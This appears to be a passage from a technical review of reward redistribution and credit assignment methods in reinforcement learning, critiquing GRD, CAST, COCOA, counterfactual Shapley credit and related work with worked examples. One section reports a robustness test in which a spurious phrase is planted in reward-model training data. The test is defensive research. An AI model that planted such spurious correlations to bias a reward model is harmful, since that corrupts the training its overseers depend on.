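Zhang and colleagues tested GRD on tasks of the first kind, eight robot tasks from the simulator MuJoCo. They summed each robot's rewards over up to 1,000 steps and revealed only the total. They compared GRD with IRCR and two versions of randomized return decomposition, running each method with five random seeds.

GRD had the highest average return on all eight tasks. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it reached about 15,000, compared with 12,500 for the best alternative. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it reached 6,500, compared with 6,000. Part of the advantage came from the compact state, since a version of GRD that gave the policy every variable as input had lower returns on all the tasks. The full comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of better credit from the effect of the compact state.

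To study the mask, the researchers varied the sparsity weight for arrows from the state to the reward in Swimmer, a small swimming robot. After a million steps, the results were:

| Sparsity weight | State variables left on | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 159 | 25 |
| 0.000003 | 50% | 220 | 102 |
| 0.000005 | 66% | 262 | 94 |
| 0.00005 | 17% | 158 | 90 |

Moderate sparsity worked best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong sparsity penalty removes variables the reward model needs, while a weak one keeps redundant variables that hurt learning. The first half of this explanation fits how a mask works, because a missing arrow can hide a variable from both the reward model and the policy, while an unnecessary arrow only makes a mistake possible.

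The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest because the runs varied widely. The scores also don't show whether the moderate mask was correct. A learned graph for Swimmer linked every state variable to the reward, which the researchers considered reasonable because moving any part of the robot can change its position. But the best setting in the table dropped a third of those variables. Without the true graph, we cannot tell whether GRD removed distractors or just made the problem smaller.

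The Ant experiments came closer to testing the graph, because 84 of the robot's 111 state variables are unused. After a million steps, the mask had mostly excluded these from the reward. The predicted step rewards also closely followed the true ones in the example episodes that Zhang and colleagues plotted. Every action variable kept its arrow to the reward, which is correct because Ant's reward includes a small penalty for each motor force. But because the mask keeps every action variable, it can't prevent a useless movement from receiving credit.

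In another Ant test, the researchers added random noise to the unused variables. GRD's performance stayed the same, while the other methods performed worse. However, the noise was present only during evaluation, after learning and credit assignment had ended. GRD's policy did not take the noisy variables as input, while the other policies took all 111 variables.

A policy could fail this test even if it had learned from perfect credit. If an input is always zero during training, the network's weights for that input get no training signal and keep their random starting values, so noise on the input later disturbs the agent's actions. A test of credit would need a distractor that varies during training and accompanies success, such as a light that tends to come on when the robot runs well. Experimenters could check whether the switch for that input turns off and whether the predicted rewards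 change when they turn the light on or off by hand.

Qu and colleagues criticize earlier work for only extracting the elements of the state that relate to the reward. Selecting relevant variables can't correct a model that uses one of them wrongly, like the spoon's signed distance in the feeding task.

### What an agent controls and what earns reward

Selvakumar's alternative to RUDDER looks only for state variables that the agent's action affects. It compares how often each variable changes after one action and after the other. If the difference is too large to be chance, it treats the decision as deserving credit. In the watch-repair task, the method recovered the true structure in all 20 runs.

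But an action can control a variable that has nothing to do with the reward. If the useless button turns on a light, the agent clearly controls the light. The method then estimates the value of pressing by averaging the returns that follow each choice. With the recorded habits, that average would favor pressing by 7. The test of control does not remove this confounding, but the method's forced trials of both actions could, provided that the agent makes them regardless of whether it has the key.

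Selvakumar considers the test impractical for language-model agents and instead gives credit to tool calls that change the state of an app. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, the success rate was 45.8% with this rule and 35.4% without it, but each figure comes from a single training run. The rule can also credit the wrong actions, since an agent can change an app's state without making progress.

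### Masks for teams

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) extend GRD to teams in *A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CAST, gives each agent its own mask over the shared state and its own hidden reward at each step. Earlier methods assumed that these individual rewards add up to the team's reward. CAST lets them combine in more complicated ways, for example when a medic's support is essential to the attackers' success. They report state-of-the-art results on a standard set of cooperation tasks.

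The method requires an invertible mixing function, so that different sets of individual rewards never produce the same mixed values. Zhang and colleagues say that the data then determine each mask, and determine each individual reward up to an invertible transformation such as a logarithm. If the mixing function isn't invertible, the individual rewards can't be recovered.

Even simple addition, which is invertible in this sense, does not seem to determine each agent's reward uniquely. Suppose that both agents' rewards already depend on whether a door is open. If we add 3 to the first agent's reward and subtract 3 from the second's whenever the door is open, the team's reward stays the same at every step. Data on team returns therefore cannot reveal the change, but the second agent now has a reason to keep the door shut. Ruling this out would require a further restriction on how the rewards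 depend on the shared state.

CAST also relies on the claim that any increasing transformation of the individual rewards leads to the same optimal policy. That holds for a single choice with a deterministic reward, but it can fail when rewards add up over time. For example, a policy that earns rewards of 3 and 3 has a higher total than one that earns 5 and 0 (6 versus 5). Squaring preserves the order of nonnegative rewards, but it changes the totals to 18 and 25, so the second policy looks better.

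### Moving reward along a graph of explanations

Explanatory World Models, the method of Corcoll and colleagues, gets its graph from a language model instead of from a fit to the returns. After dividing the reward among the events that explain an outcome, in proportion to their weights, the algorithm can repeat the division for each of those events, which may have causes of its own. In one Crafter episode, the final reward was 4. The first round moved it to collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. The second round moved some of it further back, to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which would have received nothing after one round. (The Crafter training runs that Corcoll and colleagues compared with LaRe used only one round.)

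Mistakes in the graph can't change an episode's total reward, but they can still mislead the agent. Suppose that the agent takes the key at step 2 and presses the button at step 5, for a return of 9, and that the language model gives the key a weight of 0.9 and the button 0.3. The key then receives 6.75 and the button 2.25. If the agent doesn't press the button, the return is 10 and the key receives all of it. Most algorithms judge an action only by the rewards from that step on. From step 5, pressing earns 2.25 and not pressing earns nothing, so pressing looks better even though it lowers the return by 1.

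A graph that links only the key to the reward would not fix this. All the reward would arrive at step 2, so from step 5 onward the agent would receive none whether or not it pressed the button. As with attention, positive weights also prevent the button from receiving its correct credit of −1 in a successful episode.

Repeated rounds of redistribution can also compound mistakes. If the true causes get 80% of the weight in each round, only 51% of the reward remains on the true path after three rounds. A missing causal link can stop credit before it reaches the decisive action.

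GRD's mistakes depend on the data it collects, so new episodes can correct some of them, while a language model's mistakes depend more on what it already knows. In WordCraft, where the true recipes are known, agents trained with the language model's explanations scored almost as well as agents trained with the true graph. But WordCraft's items come from a popular game and have recognizable names. In a movie recommendation task, hiding the names lowered performance. In a similar task with videos, where the language model saw mainly anonymous identifiers, the agent did worse than one trained on the original step rewards.

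One experiment compared a language model's explanation with a known mechanism. Simulated users left when recommendations became too repetitive. The model correctly proposed avoiding repeated topics, but only those from the last five videos, which was the wrong time window. Following this rule raised the agent's average return from 3.8 to 6.7, compared with 15.7 for the exact rule. Extending the proposed rule to all earlier videos gave 13.2. The agents followed these rules directly instead of learning from redistributed reward, but the result shows that an approximately correct explanation can miss most of the possible improvement.

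### Looking for relationships that stay the same

Another way to find causes is to check whether a relationship holds under different conditions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses the example of photographs of cows, which often have green backgrounds. How often depends on where people took the pictures, so a model must ignore the background to work on pictures from other places. According to *Invariant Policy Optimization* (2020), a set of variables contains the direct causes of an outcome if and only if the outcome's probabilities, given those variables, stay the same under every intervention that doesn't act on the outcome itself.

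For redistribution, the different conditions could be different policies. Suppose that a second agent also takes the key half the time, but presses the button in 10% of the episodes with the key and 90% of those without. The best least-squares fits for the two agents are:

| Inputs | Credit from the first agent's data | Credit from the second agent's data |
|---|---|---|
| button only | button +7 | button −9 |
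| key only | key +9.2 | key +10.8 |
| both | key +10, button −1 | key +10, button −1 |

Only the model with both inputs produces the same result both times, and that result is correct. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) applies this kind of search to reinforcement learning, looking for the smallest set of features that predicts equally well across environments.

The test would miss the error if the second agent had the same habits as the first, because the button's credit would be 7 in both sets of data. If the real cause is missing from the inputs, as with the lamp, the test can still reject the button's unstable credit, but it can't find the button's true effect of −1.

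No published method appears to apply this test to return decomposition. The closest is *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024), which learns a reward function from recorded demonstrations rather than from returns. It penalizes rewards whose fit varies between demonstrations, and its experiments retrain simulated robots on the learned reward after changing the robots' dynamics.

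Applying invariance to redistribution would be fairly natural, because an agent's policy changes as it learns. One could label each episode with the version of the agent that produced it and prefer step rewards that fit every version's episodes equally well. This would help detect useless habits that come and go during training, but not those that every version shares.

### Reward models that ignore irrelevant features

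Researchers have tested invariance more thoroughly in models that score language-model answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CausalRM, which splits its internal description of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Only the causal part can affect the score. A second predictor uses the non-causal part to predict which answer people prefer, and training changes the description so that this predictor fails. A penalty also limits how much information the causal part can hold.

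CausalRM was somewhat better than a standard reward model at picking the preferred answer, and language models trained with it solved more mathematics problems:

| Measure | Standard reward model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| picks the better mathematics answer, familiar data | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| picks the better mathematics answer, new data | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| picks the better dialogue answer, familiar data | 70.6% | 72.3% |
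| picks the better dialogue answer, new data | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| correct answers after training, familiar problems | 67.8% | 74.0% |
| correct answers after training, new problems | 83.1% | 89.6% |

After training, the best earlier method, GoalRM, reached 72.5% on familiar problems and 88.5% on new ones, so the gain over it was much smaller.

In a test more relevant to spurious credit, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the dialogue training data and 20% of the rejected ones. A model could get 80% of the training pairs right by choosing the answer with the phrase and guessing when both or neither had it. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training on clean data, the standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points on familiar data and 5.8 on new data, while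 CausalRM's fell by 1.7 and 1.1.

It isn't clear why the method is so resistant to the planted phrase. Its second predictor removes anything that helps predict preferences from the non-causal part. The planted phrase helps a great deal, so that pressure alone would push it into the causal part. The limit on information may explain the result, but nothing in the training objective distinguishes a real cause from a reliable correlate.

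CausalRM also scores whole answers, and Yang and colleagues leave scoring separate steps to future work. A whole-answer model that ignores the phrase removes one source of wrong credit, but it doesn't show which reasoning step deserves the score.

Another approach is to train the model directly on what to ignore. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains on pairs of answers that differ only in irrelevant features and labels each pair a tie. All the variants that used such pairs were more robust than one trained only on changes to relevant features. Such pairs are hard to make. Shortening an answer, for instance, may also remove part of its argument.

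*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) addresses models that score reasoning steps, where features such as style and step length influence both the reasoning and the score. It uses backdoor adjustment, a standard statistical method that compares cases with the same value of the confounder and then averages the comparisons. In the key example, pressing the button lowers the return by 1 both in episodes with the key and in those without it, so the adjusted effect is −1 instead of 7. The adjustment works only for confounders that the researchers have identified and can measure.

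### When the data hide the cause

A model can sometimes infer a hidden confounder from the rest of the episode. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that does this before assigning credit. In one of its tests, a blackjack deck contains mostly low or mostly high cards, and the agent must work out which. The method identified the hidden condition every time in all four test environments and did as well as an agent that was told the condition. These cases were favorable because the condition stayed fixed for the whole episode and left clear evidence.

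*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses proxy variables, which are observations that depend on the hidden factor. With the lamp missing, the sound of a draft through the open door might serve as a proxy. The observations must carry enough information to distinguish the hidden states, so the sound would not help if it were the same whether the door was open or closed.

When neither approach is possible, the data may still set limits on an action's effect. Suppose we know only that returns lie between −1 and 10. In the recorded lamp episodes, the agent presses half the time and then averages 8. Had it also pressed in the other half, those episodes could have returned at most 10 each. Pressing every time would therefore average at most

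0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9

By the same reasoning, always pressing would average at least 3.5, and never pressing would average between 0 and 5.5. The true averages are 4 for always pressing and 5 for never pressing. Because the ranges overlap, these data can't show which choice is better, but an ordinary return predictor would confidently predict a higher return for pressing.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) use such upper limits to build potentials for reward shaping in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*. They work backward from the end of the episode, calculating the highest value of each state that is consistent with the recorded data. If several policies supplied data, they take the lowest of the upper limits. In the lamp example, data from the second agent, with its opposite habits, would reduce the upper limit for pressing to 5 and leave the limit for not pressing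 at 5.5. The limits would then rank the choices correctly, although they still wouldn't prove which is better.

Their main example is a robot that learns to walk from recordings of two demonstrators who could sense the right step size for keeping their balance. The learning robot can't sense it. Its true prospects are slightly better when it is stable, but value estimates that ignore the confounding fail to show this:

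| Source of the estimate | Value when unstable | Value when stable |
|---|---|---|
| truth for the learning robot | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| recordings of a skilled demonstrator | 10 | 10 |
| recordings of an unskilled demonstrator | −23 | −42 |
| upper limits from both recordings | 9.0 | 9.5 |

Estimates from the unskilled demonstrator would penalize the robot for becoming stable. The upper limits are too high, but shaping rewards depend on the difference between them, which is exactly right.

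Li and colleagues also tested the method in four small grid worlds with wind that only the demonstrators could sense. In three of them, the agent had to avoid lava. One demonstrator took a risky route only when there was no wind, so its recordings made the route look safe. Shaping with ordinary value estimates attracted the learning agent to that route and slowed its progress, while shaping with the upper limits led it to the best route efficiently. In the fourth world, which had no lava, the upper limits gave no advantage over the other shaping methods.

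Because these rewards are potential-based, even badly confounded potentials don't change which policy is optimal, though they can slow learning. However, the method assumes that the recordings include the reward at every step, and it keeps the original rewards rather than redistributing a final return.

An agent that can still act may do better by testing its learned causal graph. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) rewards an agent for actions that could expose mistakes in the graph, then uses the new data to correct it. In a grid world, this produced better graphs than data from random behavior or from an agent pursuing the task reward. If an agent always takes the key and presses the button together, such a reward could encourage it to take the key alone, much as Efroni and colleagues' exploration bonus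 does.

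## Do counterfactual comparisons assign credit more accurately?

Counterfactual comparisons can avoid the confounding that causes return predictors to misassign credit. They work best when a simulator can replay the episode with a different action. Some methods instead use recorded episodes to estimate how another action would have changed the outcome. Those estimates still depend on the model's input variables and on the outcome being compared.

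### Credit for reaching a state

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) starts from a state the agent has reached and asks how relevant an earlier action was to reaching it. The answer can take the form of a coefficient,

w(s, a, u) = p(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and p(a | s, u) is the probability that it chose a, given that outcome u followed. If the agent takes a key half the time, but always took it when u followed, the coefficient for taking the key is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. An action's credit is the sum of the later rewards, each multiplied by its coefficient.

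The original method uses the later state as the outcome u. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) shows that this choice produces "spurious contributions", because a state also contains details of earlier actions that are unrelated to the reward.

Their main test is a simplified version of Key-to-Door, the task Raposo and colleagues used, with apples of random value and a treasure behind the door. Because the state always shows whether the agent has the key, taking the key counts as a contribution to every later state. That includes states where the agent picks an apple, so taking the key receives credit for the apples.

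In the longest version, each apple is worth 0.02 or 0.18 and the treasure is worth only 0.04. Suppose that the agent takes the key in half of the episodes, opens the door whenever it can, and collects 100 apples worth 10 in total. The credit for taking the key is then:

| Episode | Outcome is the state | Outcome is the reward |
|---|---|---|
| with the key | +10.04 | +0.04 |
| without the key | −10 | 0 |
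| average | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Both averages are correct, because taking the key is worth 0.02 more than what the agent usually does. The spurious contributions here don't bias the state-based credit, but they make it swing between about +10 and −10, so the agent needs far more episodes to detect the 0.02 difference.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, state-based credit is no better than REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which credits each action with all the reward that follows it. Camera images and continuous measurements come close to this condition, since almost any action changes them slightly. The paper gives the example of a musician whose exact finger position matters a lot on a violin but very little on a keyboard. State-based credit treats the finger movement as equally important on both.

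### Credit for reaching a reward

Meulemans and colleagues' method, COCOA, uses the reward itself as the outcome. An apple worth 0.18 is equally likely with and without the key, so the coefficient is zero and the key gets no credit for the apple. The coefficient for the treasure is 1. They prove that, in a simplified case with one decision and one final reward, no other valid choice of outcome gives less noisy updates.

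They tested this with 30 runs of each method, with 100 steps between the key and the door. They first computed the coefficients exactly, to separate the effect of the choice of outcome from errors in learning the coefficients. The reward-based method solved the task almost immediately, as fast as an algorithm given the true value of every action. The state-based method did only slightly better than REINFORCE and never learned to take the key consistently. When neural networks learned the coefficients, the reward-based method still learned fastest.

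State-based credit can still be useful. Alipov and colleagues adapted hindsight credit to Atari games. When they could estimate the hindsight probabilities accurately, their method outperformed a standard algorithm in many games where credit assignment matters.

Reward-based credit has its own problem when unrelated rewards have the same value. If the treasure were worth 0.02, like half of the apples, a reward of 0.02 would come from an episode with the key 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. A network could credit the key only by learning that tiny difference. When Meulemans and colleagues gave the treasure the same value as one kind of apple, the reward-based method performed noticeably worse. A variant that identifies rewards by learned features of the rewarding object still performed well.

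The opposite problem arises when every outcome has its own reward value, because the reward then records irrelevant actions just as a detailed state does. In the running example, an agent with the key gets 9 if it presses the button and 10 if it doesn't, so the final total reveals the press. Pressing then receives the following credit, relative to not pressing:

| Episode with the key | One total at the end | Door and button as separate rewards |
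|---|---|---|
| button pressed (90%) | +10 | −1.11 |
| button not pressed (10%) | −100 | 0 |
| average | −1 | −1 |

The average is correct either way, but with a single total it combines a few very large negative credits with many positive ones. Reward redistribution is meant for this situation, in which the agent sees only the total. Meulemans and colleagues suggest treating such rewards as slightly random, so that several states could have produced the same reward.

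The calculation also assumes that the model's input includes the key when the agent decides whether to press the button. If it doesn't, the confounding returns in full, and pressing gets 7 more credit than not pressing, the same error a return predictor makes when the button is its only input. Despite its name, the coefficient describes how often actions and outcomes occur together. It measures an action's effect only if the state includes every common cause of the action and the outcome.

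Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that their coefficients compare averages over random events. A strict counterfactual would change only the action and keep the random events of the actual episode the same.

### Replaying an episode with other actions

Counterfactual Shapley credit assignment aims at that stricter comparison. Li and colleagues, whose coin-flip task appeared at the start, require credit to meet four criteria:

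- Admissibility: an action that did not affect the outcome gets no credit.
- Power: an action that did affect the outcome gets some credit.
- Normality: of two actions with equal effects, the one that departs more from what the baseline policy would probably have done gets more credit.
- Effect scaling: against the same baseline, a larger effect earns more credit.

The baseline policy supplies the alternative actions. It can be a random policy, a fixed reference policy or the agent's own current policy, which all of the training experiments use.

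To compute credit, the method replays a finished episode in a simulator from the same starting state and replaces some of its actions with new ones from the baseline. At every other step, it keeps the original action if the replay is in the same state as the original episode, and uses the current policy if it isn't. If both the state and the action match the original, the replay reuses the recorded next state and reward. Otherwise, the simulator samples new ones.

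The effect of replacing an action can depend on which other actions have already been replaced, so the method averages this effect over all possible orders of replacement. The average is the action's Shapley value, which comes from a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among players, in this case the actions.

Take an episode with the key taken and the button pressed, for a return of 9, and let the baseline be the policy with the recorded habits. If the replay replaces the key choice first, the average return drops from 9 to 4.45, and replacing the button choice as well raises it to 4.5. If it replaces the button choice first, the average rises from 9 to 9.1 and then drops to 4.5. The key's credit is the average of the two drops, 4.55 and 4.6. The same procedure for all four kinds of episode gives:

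| Key | Button | Return | Credit for the key choice | Credit for the button choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taken | pressed | 9 | +4.575 | −0.075 |
| taken | not pressed | 10 | +4.825 | +0.675 |
| not taken | pressed | −1 | −4.825 | −0.675 |
| not taken | not pressed | 0 | −4.575 | +0.075 |

Pressing the button always gets less credit than leaving it alone, although pressing it is still linked to success in the recorded behavior. The replay breaks that link by changing one choice while keeping the other. This would work even if the agent could not see the key, as long as the simulator tracks it.

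Replay can also separate two acts that always occur together, which no amount of recorded data can do. If an agent presses the button exactly when it has the key, a random baseline gives the key a credit of 4.75 and the button −0.25. If the baseline is instead the agent's own policy, and the agent takes the key in half of the episodes, an episode with both acts gives the key 4.5 and the button zero. This baseline hides the cost of pressing because an agent with the key would always press again. Li and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent needs a key to reach the goal. A random baseline gives similar credit to almost all 13 steps of the best route, while a baseline that walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls gives almost no credit to the steps after the door.

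The credits in the table are still slightly wrong. Pressing the button gets 0.75 less credit than not pressing it, when it should get 1 less. The key choice absorbs the difference, getting 0.25 less credit when the agent later presses the button. This happens because the original button choice counts only if the replay is still in the original state. In half of the orders, the replay replaces the key choice first, and half of those replacements lead to a different state, where the policy chooses again.

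The criterion of power can fail too. Suppose the agent makes two turns and gets a reward of 1 if they are in the same direction. Its policy always turns left, and the baseline always turns right. Changing one turn from right to left loses the reward if the other turn is right, and gains it if the other turn is left. The Shapley average weights these two cases equally, so each turn gets zero credit. In their proof of this criterion, Li and colleagues note that at least one term in the average is nonzero, but overlook that other terms can have the opposite sign.

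### How much luck does the replay hold fixed?

Li and colleagues' replay rule, as printed, reuses the recorded random outcomes only where both the state and the action match the original. In the coin-flip task, the coin adds 0 or 100 to the return and the action adds 0 or 1, so the action's effect is exactly 1 if the coin stays fixed. But under this rule, changing the action means a new flip, so the difference in return can be −99, 1 or 101. The difference correctly averages 1, but each estimate of the action's credit again depends on the coin.

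An irrelevant state detail can have the same effect on an action that doesn't affect the return. Suppose an agent presses a useless button half the time, the button lights a lamp, and a coin flip then sets the return to 100 for heads or 0 for tails. In a replay without the press, the lamp is off, so the state is different and the coin is flipped again. Pressing the button therefore gets an average credit of +25 in an episode with heads and −25 in one with tails. These credits cancel over many episodes, but admissibility fails in each one. Irrelevant state details cause a similar problem in hindsight credit.

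Li and colleagues assume that luck is independent across states and actions, and argue that any environment can be described this way without changing its best policy. They are right, but the choice of description affects the credit. Using one coin flip for both actions produces exactly the same data as using a separate flip for each, so we can't tell from experience alone which comparison is right for a particular episode. A designer who controls the simulator can choose to use the same flip for both.

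### Estimating the credit from one replay

An episode of 100 steps has 2^100 possible sets of actions to replace, so the method samples a few. A single replay gives f, the original return minus the replayed one, and the method uses it to update the credit of every action at once. With T actions and k of them replaced, an action's weight is

- 1 / (T × C(T − 1, k − 1)) if the replay replaced it
- −1 / (T × C(T − 1, k)) if it did not

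where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. Dividing by the probability of sampling that set makes the estimate correct on average. Li and colleagues derive the sampling probabilities that minimize a bound on the variance, which favor very small and very large sets.

The average can hide a lot of noise. With only the key and the button, the formula samples each of the three possible sets a third of the time. For the episode with a return of 9, the estimates are:

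| Choices replaced | Average f | Estimate for the key | Estimate for the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | 4.55 | +6.83 | −6.83 |
| button | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| both | 4.50 | +6.75 | +6.75 |
| average | | +4.58 | −0.08 |

An action with no effect would also get large credits of both signs from single replays, because every action's estimate uses the same f. Li and colleagues argue that their method reduces noise by giving zero credit to all non-causes. This is true of the exact values but not of estimates from a single replay, which they use in two of their three training tasks. A learned value function can shorten the replays and reduce the noise, but it introduces a bias that depends on its errors.

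### Results on three small tasks

In SkillLuck, an agent makes 100 choices, the first of which selects a branch. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip near the start determines this instead. No other action affects the reward. Li and colleagues compared their method, φ-PPO, with standard algorithms and earlier credit assignment methods, including RUDDER and COCOA, in 50 runs per condition. A run succeeded if the agent chose the best action more than 90% of the time at every decision that mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

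Without added noise, several of the other methods did as well as φ-PPO or better. When every reward had random noise with a standard deviation of 3, φ-PPO did better than all the other methods. Over an episode, that noise adds up to a standard deviation of about 29, while the better branch is worth only about 0.45 more.

In the Fork task, a harsher version, only the first of 100 actions affects the final reward, and each reward has noise with a standard deviation of 10. In 1,000 runs per method, φ-PPO succeeded every time, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO. The agent only has to learn one choice between two actions, so 58% is not much better than guessing. Li and colleagues explain that REINFORCE drifts at random and that the noise overwhelms PPO's limit on the size of its updates.

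The proposed explanation for φ-PPO's success is that shared noise cancels in the comparison, but the printed replay rule does not fully support this. The final reward depends on the first choice, so the state has to record it. Changing that choice therefore changes every later state, and the replay draws new noise at every step. For the other 99 actions, most of the noise does cancel. The method might succeed because those actions cause less disturbance, or because the software shares noise more widely than the printed rule does. Testing the method without shared noise would help distinguish between these explanations.

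The Combinatorial Lock tests delay instead of noise. The agent must choose correctly up to 25 times in a row to earn a reward of 1. At any point it can instead end the episode for about half that reward. Every run started with one perfect episode in memory, so the agent didn't have to find a success before learning from it. With 20 runs per setting, φ-PPO with prioritized replay was the only method that still worked beyond 10 steps.

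Prioritized replay trains the agent more often on stored episodes that contain large credits. φ-PPO failed without it, and adding it to PPO alone didn't work either. Even φ-PPO with prioritized replay got worse on long chains, because random replacements rarely preserve a perfect sequence. If the policy is right half the time, 12 replaced choices will all be correct in one of every 4,096 replays on average.

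Choosing episodes by the size of their credit could also favor lucky episodes, as RUDDER's lessons buffer can. The method uses weights to correct for this selection, but with the published settings they reach full strength only after 100,000 training iterations, and the lock experiment stopped at 10,000 episodes.

These tasks show that the method can cope with noise and delay, but they don't test confounding, because no useless action regularly accompanies success. The calculation for the key and the button suggests that replay would do well with confounding, and adding such a button to SkillLuck would be a simple way to check.

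### How RUDDER compares

Li and colleagues also rate earlier methods against their criteria, using the Fork task as an example. They find that RUDDER meets one criterion, that credit adds up to the return. They judge that it gives credit to non-causes, only partly ensures that causes receive credit, and fails on normality and effect scaling. They argue that this happens because a learned sequence model mixes the effects of actions with the randomness of the environment.

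Li and colleagues' lower rating for RUDDER is fair for a single episode, because RUDDER credits luck to the agent's next action. But the rating doesn't distinguish noise from lasting errors. If RUDDER's predictions are perfect and made from complete states, that luck cancels when the agent compares actions in the same state. Under the replay rule as printed, counterfactual Shapley credit also contains luck that cancels only on average, yet Li and colleagues give it the top rating.

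The sums also differ. Counterfactual Shapley credits add up to the return minus the return of a replay in which the baseline makes every choice. In the table for the key and the button, that replay's return is 4.5.

### Does the redistribution preserve the best policy?

Li and colleagues claim that the policies with the highest expected total credit are also those with the highest expected return. This can't be true when the baseline is the agent's own policy. A replay in which that policy makes every choice is simply another episode of the same agent, with the same expected return, so the expected total credit is zero for every policy:

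| Policy | Return | Return of the full replay | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes only the key | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| does both | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| presses only the button | −1 | −1 | 0 |

This measure scores the worst policy the same as the best. According to one of the paper's proofs, the expected credit is zero at the best policy, and the same argument applies to any other policy.

The proof treats the baseline incorrectly. The proof's premise that the replayed return doesn't depend on the actions in the original episode is correct. But its conclusion that changing the policy leaves the replay's expected return unchanged is false, because the replay uses the same policy.

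A weaker claim holds if the baseline is a frozen copy of the current policy, renewed before each update. A small change to the agent then changes the expected total credit and the true return by exactly the same amount, so each update based on total credit points in the right direction on average. Baselines in ordinary policy-gradient methods work the same way. If the reference policy never changes, the original claim about total credit also holds, because the total is then the return minus a constant.

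There is a further gap between the proof and the algorithm. The proof multiplies the total credit of an episode by the update for every action, whereas the method is meant to judge each action by its own credit and the credits that follow. With the agent's own policy as the baseline and no discounting, the replay rule implies that an action's average credit is

(chance that the replay is still in the original state) × (the action's advantage)

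The chance is averaged over all orders of replacement. For the button it is 0.75, which explains the missing quarter. The chance can be much smaller late in an episode. If the policy would repeat each earlier choice half the time, and any change leads to a different state, the chance is about 0.20 after nine earlier choices and 0.08 after 24.

Because the factor is never negative, it doesn't make a worse action look better in the same state. If the agent stores a separate policy for each state, the factor only slows learning about late actions. In a neural network, where one update affects many states, late mistakes could count for too little compared with early ones. The factor approaches 1 as the policy becomes more consistent.

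Dividing credit fairly can also create bad incentives. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) study a creator who can produce a result in several ways, some of which rely on other people's work. Suppose one way is worth 0.1 and is entirely the creator's own work, while another is worth 1 but relies entirely on someone else's. Shapley's rule gives the creator 0.1 for the first and nothing for the second, so the creator prefers the less valuable one. They prove that any rule with a few basic fairness properties has this problem. Their result concerns separate players who each want more credit, and would apply to a single agent only if a method rewarded each decision for its own share alone, regardless of the total.

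### What replay requires

The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try a different action. Many games and robot simulators allow this, and a language model can sample new continuations from any point in a text. A physical robot can't undo a spill, and a person would remember the first attempt at a conversation. A learned simulator could be used instead, but it may have learned the same false links between events as a return predictor.

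Replays also require more computation, since one replay per episode doubles the number of simulated steps per episode. On SkillLuck and Fork, φ-PPO more than made up for this by needing at most about a quarter as many episodes. On the Combinatorial Lock, it used 16 replays per episode and lost its advantage when Li and colleagues counted all simulated steps.

All of these experiments used environments with few distinct states (DoorKey has 400), where a replay can easily return to exactly the same state. In a robot simulation, a slightly different movement changes every later position, so under the printed rule the replay would almost never match the original again. Li and colleagues leave tests on Atari games and simulated robots to future work, along with environments where the luck at different steps is correlated.
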